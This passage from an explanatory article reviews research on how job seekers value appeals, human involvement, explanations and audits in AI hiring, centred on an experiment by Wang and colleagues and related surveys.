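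Older experiments support Lind and Tyler's view. Robert Folger found in 1977 that having a say reduced people's sense of injustice even when it did not improve their result. Lind and two colleagues found in 1990 that having a say made a procedure seem fairer even when it came too late to affect the decision. The two accounts can both be partly true. Gerald Leventhal's 1980 tests of a fair procedure included consistency, accuracy and the chance to correct a decision. Stephen Gilliland applied this research to hiring in 1993. In his theory, as *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* summarises it, applicants consider whether a selection method relates to the job, gives them a chance to show what they can do, treats everyone consistently, comes with an explanation and treats them with respect.

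The two accounts predict different results when a system makes more mistakes. With an error rate of 10%, a system wrongly rejects 20 of 200 qualified applicants. At 30% it rejects 60, so an appeal has three times as many mistakes to correct. If job seekers valued appeals only for correcting mistakes, and in proportion to the number of mistakes, the effect would average 0.156 but rise from about 0.08 at the lowest error rate to 0.23 at the highest. If they valued appeals as a sign of respect, the effect would stay about the same.

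### Appeals did not gain value as errors rose

The appeal's effect changed by 0.001 between the lowest and highest error rates. But a small study can easily miss a real change, so Wang and colleagues used an *equivalence test*. Before looking at the data, they decided that any change smaller than 0.05 in either direction would be too small to matter. They then calculated the range of changes that were plausible given the data and checked whether all of it fell between −0.05 and +0.05.

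| Feature | Change in its effect as errors rise from 10% to 30% | Plausible range | Within the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | +0.001 | −0.020 to 0.022 | Yes |
| Opt-out | +0.005 | −0.016 to 0.026 | Yes |
| Explanation | +0.010 | −0.011 to 0.030 | Yes |
| Bias audit | +0.012 | −0.009 to 0.032 | Yes |
| Human involvement | −0.046 | −0.067 to −0.025 | No |

This result is clear for the appeal, because its value would have had to rise by about 0.16 to keep pace with the errors. The test is less demanding for the audit, whose whole effect is only 0.068. A rise of 0.03 would pass the test and still increase the audit's value by nearly half.

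Participants did notice the error rates. They chose 64% of the systems with the lowest rate and 36% of those with the highest, and 92% correctly said afterwards that the rate had varied.

The exception is human involvement, whose advantage over AI alone was 0.285 at an error rate of 10%, 0.289 at 20% and 0.239 at 30%. The drop at 30% is the opposite of what the error-correction account predicts, but there was no clear change under another common statistical model, so it would be unwise to conclude that people lose faith in human decision-makers as errors become more common.

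The wording may also make this a poor test of why people want a human. The error rate described the whole system, so participants could reasonably assume that it already included the human's mistakes. If so, the 30% of qualified applicants wrongly rejected would be those who remained after any corrections the human made. An appeal comes after the rejection, so it could still lower that rate.

### Other reasons for a steady value

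The steady value that participants placed on appeals across error rates doesn't prove that they wanted them as a sign of respect. Wang and colleagues point out that participants may have doubted that appeals work in a system with many errors. If they believed that appeals would reverse half of wrongful rejections at an error rate of 10%, but only a sixth at 30%, they would expect appeals to help 5 of every 100 qualified applicants in both cases. The value of an appeal would then stay the same even for someone who cared only about correcting errors. Participants may also have taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system made fewer errors than stated.

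Participants, who had to compare twelve entries on a screen eight times, may also have counted the good features on each side without working out how one affects another. Each feature would then have the same value whatever the error rate, which is roughly what happened with the appeal, the opt-out, the explanation and the audit. The appeal was worth slightly more when a human was already involved (by 0.025), but this result also disappeared in the alternative model.

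A follow-up experiment could separate these possibilities by telling participants how often appeals succeed. If they valued an appeal that reverses 2% of rejections as much as one that reverses 40%, the explanation based on respect would be much stronger. The experiment could also include a system that makes no errors, where an appeal has nothing to correct.

Whichever explanation is right, the practical result for employers is that making the software more accurate did not reduce the demand for an appeal within the range tested. Whether reviewers actually correct errors is a separate question, and the experiments with recruiters gave mixed results on it.

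### What real applicants did

The participants were on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They had to choose between two imaginary systems, and nobody's job depended on the answer. They are not a representative sample of American job seekers, and none of them had just been rejected. Joel Brockner and Batia Wiesenfeld concluded in 1996 that fair procedures matter most to people who get a bad result, so Ines might value an appeal more than these participants did.

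Applicants for real jobs seem to care less about whether AI or a person assesses them. Avery and colleagues varied the next step for 3,296 applicants for technology jobs. Among those who only had to click a link to confirm their interest, 85% did so, compared with 40% of those invited to record answers to interview questions. Applicants were 3 percentage points less likely to complete the interview if told that AI, rather than the hiring team, would assess the recording, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

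This doesn't directly contradict the 0.287 that participants gave to a human decision, because the technology applicants saw only one arrangement and were told who would assess the recording, not who would make the final decision. But it suggests that a strong preference in a survey may have little effect on someone who wants the job.

Most of the applicants in the Philippines chose an AI interviewer when they could, but they may still have wanted a person to decide whether to hire them. Jabarian and Henkel had told them that a human recruiter would make the decision whichever interviewer they picked. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* suggests that the applicants may have found the AI fairer, more standardised or more convenient, since it is always available.

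The imaginary systems also offered every feature without drawbacks. A real appeal takes time and may fail, and an opt-out can count against the person who uses it. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model that Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi built with data from the same applicants. Applicants with lower test scores were more likely to choose the AI interviewer, so an employer that notices this could think less of anyone who chooses it. In the model, workers benefit from having a choice if employers ignore which interviewer they chose. If employers consider that choice when judging applicants, weaker applicants end up worse off than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random, even when everyone understands what is happening.

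Something similar could happen with CV screening, though opting out might signal the opposite. If people with employment gaps opt out more often because they expect the software to mark them down, a recruiter may come to associate opting out with gaps. Applicants who opt out would then face that risk as well as the risk that nobody reads their application. Participants who knew about either risk might have valued the opt-out at less than 0.129.

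### What job seekers told Greenhouse

Greenhouse asked more directly about the law in a commercial survey of 2,832 active job seekers in the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland, Australia and Germany, according to Human Resources Director's *AI in hiring leaves most job seekers rejected without a conversation* (2026). Around nine in ten wanted at least one legal requirement for employers that use AI in interviews. The most popular were advance notice (55%), human review before a rejection (52%) and an explanation of what the AI scores (48%). Because this review would come before the rejection, it counts here as human involvement, not an appeal.

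The survey supports Wang and colleagues' finding that job seekers want both a person and an explanation. But human involvement was only four points ahead of an explanation in the survey, whereas it had about twice the effect in the experiment. The survey's format probably accounts for much of this difference, because respondents could evidently select several requirements without giving anything up. The percentages also show how many people want something, but not how much they want it. Advance notice was the most common choice in the survey, but the experiment didn't include it, so neither study shows what job seekers would give up to get it.

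The questions were about interviews, and people may feel differently about software that reads a CV. Greenhouse also sells recruiting software, including a voice AI product for interviews, and it benefits if employers conclude that candidates will accept such interviews under a few conditions. That is a reason to be careful with its finding that 68% to 71% of people who had tried each type of AI interview said it let them show their skills well. 76% said the same of their latest interview with a human, but 90% reported at least one problem with that interview, most often that the interviewer had decided on first impressions.

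### Research that disagrees

Yurrita and colleagues reported in 2023 that people in an experiment on loan decisions thought a decision fairer if they could contest it. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) notes that they found no evidence of an effect from having a human oversee the algorithm. Wang and colleagues suggest that their own result differs because their participants read that a human makes the decision, not that one supervises the algorithm. If so, an employer that tells applicants its software operates "under human oversight" may reassure very few of them.

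Kern, Gerdon and colleagues (2022), in *Humans versus machines*, found that people accepted decisions by a human and an algorithm together as readily as decisions by a human alone, and accepted purely algorithmic decisions less. This fits the new results from Wang and colleagues and adds a comparison with human-only decisions, which their experiment lacked because every system it described used AI in some way.

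How an appeal works may matter more than who carries it out. Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Lyons and colleagues, in which rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who the reviewer was. The hiring experiment described every appeal as a human re-review and did not say how long it would take. For Ines, a review that takes 75 days, by which time someone else has the job, would be worth much less than one that takes two.

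Performance mattered more in other studies. In *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, Bansak and Paulson (2024) had about 9,000 people choose between decision-makers for bank loans and pretrial release. Efficiency, measured by how many borrowers defaulted or how many defendants committed crimes, mattered most. A gap in error rates between white and minority groups mattered least, similar to the low value job seekers placed on the bias audit. But these respondents were judging decisions about other people, who would be harmed by any mistake.

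The evidence on explanations is mixed. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) report seven studies with 2,475 participants, who wanted to understand AI decisions however accurate the system was. According to Wang and colleagues, however, those participants rated understanding the decisions as less important when the system was more accurate. The error-correction account predicts this decline, but it conflicts with the hiring experiment, where the value of explanations stayed steady.

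Two British citizens' juries gave explanations more weight than the job seekers did. Each jury's 18 members spent five days comparing AI systems that differed in accuracy and in how explainable their results were. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports that, outside healthcare, the jurors valued explanations at least as much as accuracy, partly because an explanation helps people learn and improve their prospects. In the hiring experiment, an explanation had less than half the effect of cutting errors from 30% to 10%. The jurors had days to think about what someone could do with an explanation, whereas the job seekers only briefly read the words "meaningful explanation".

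### Doubting the system and applying anyway

Wang and colleagues also asked participants whether an employer that uses AI in hiring has the right to decide this way, and whether they would apply to such an employer. On a scale of 1 to 5, the average was 2.85 for legitimacy and 3.24 for willingness to apply. Participants who considered the system more legitimate were usually more willing to apply, but 7.8%, or about 150 people, doubted its legitimacy and still intended to apply.

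That group is fairly small, and each average comes from a single question. But the result helps explain why job postings in Ontario that disclosed AI drew about as many applications as other postings. An employer can't take a steady flow of applications as evidence that applicants accept how it treats them.

Two Greenhouse surveys asked different questions about walking away, which may explain why their figures look inconsistent. In the October survey, only 10% said they would withdraw if they could not talk to a human at first. In *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview* (2026), a survey from May, 38% said they had left a hiring process because it included an AI interview. Someone who has applied for 80 jobs might have walked away from one and still say she would probably stay in the next.

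Others stay in the process and try to beat it. In the October survey, 62% of American respondents had used at least one tactic to get past screening software, and 40% of those, or about a quarter of all American respondents, had added skills or keywords they did not have. The survey does not show whether these respondents were the ones who thought the software illegitimate, and some would no doubt exaggerate to a human too. But an employer that counts only applications would miss this reaction, because padded and honest CVs count the same.
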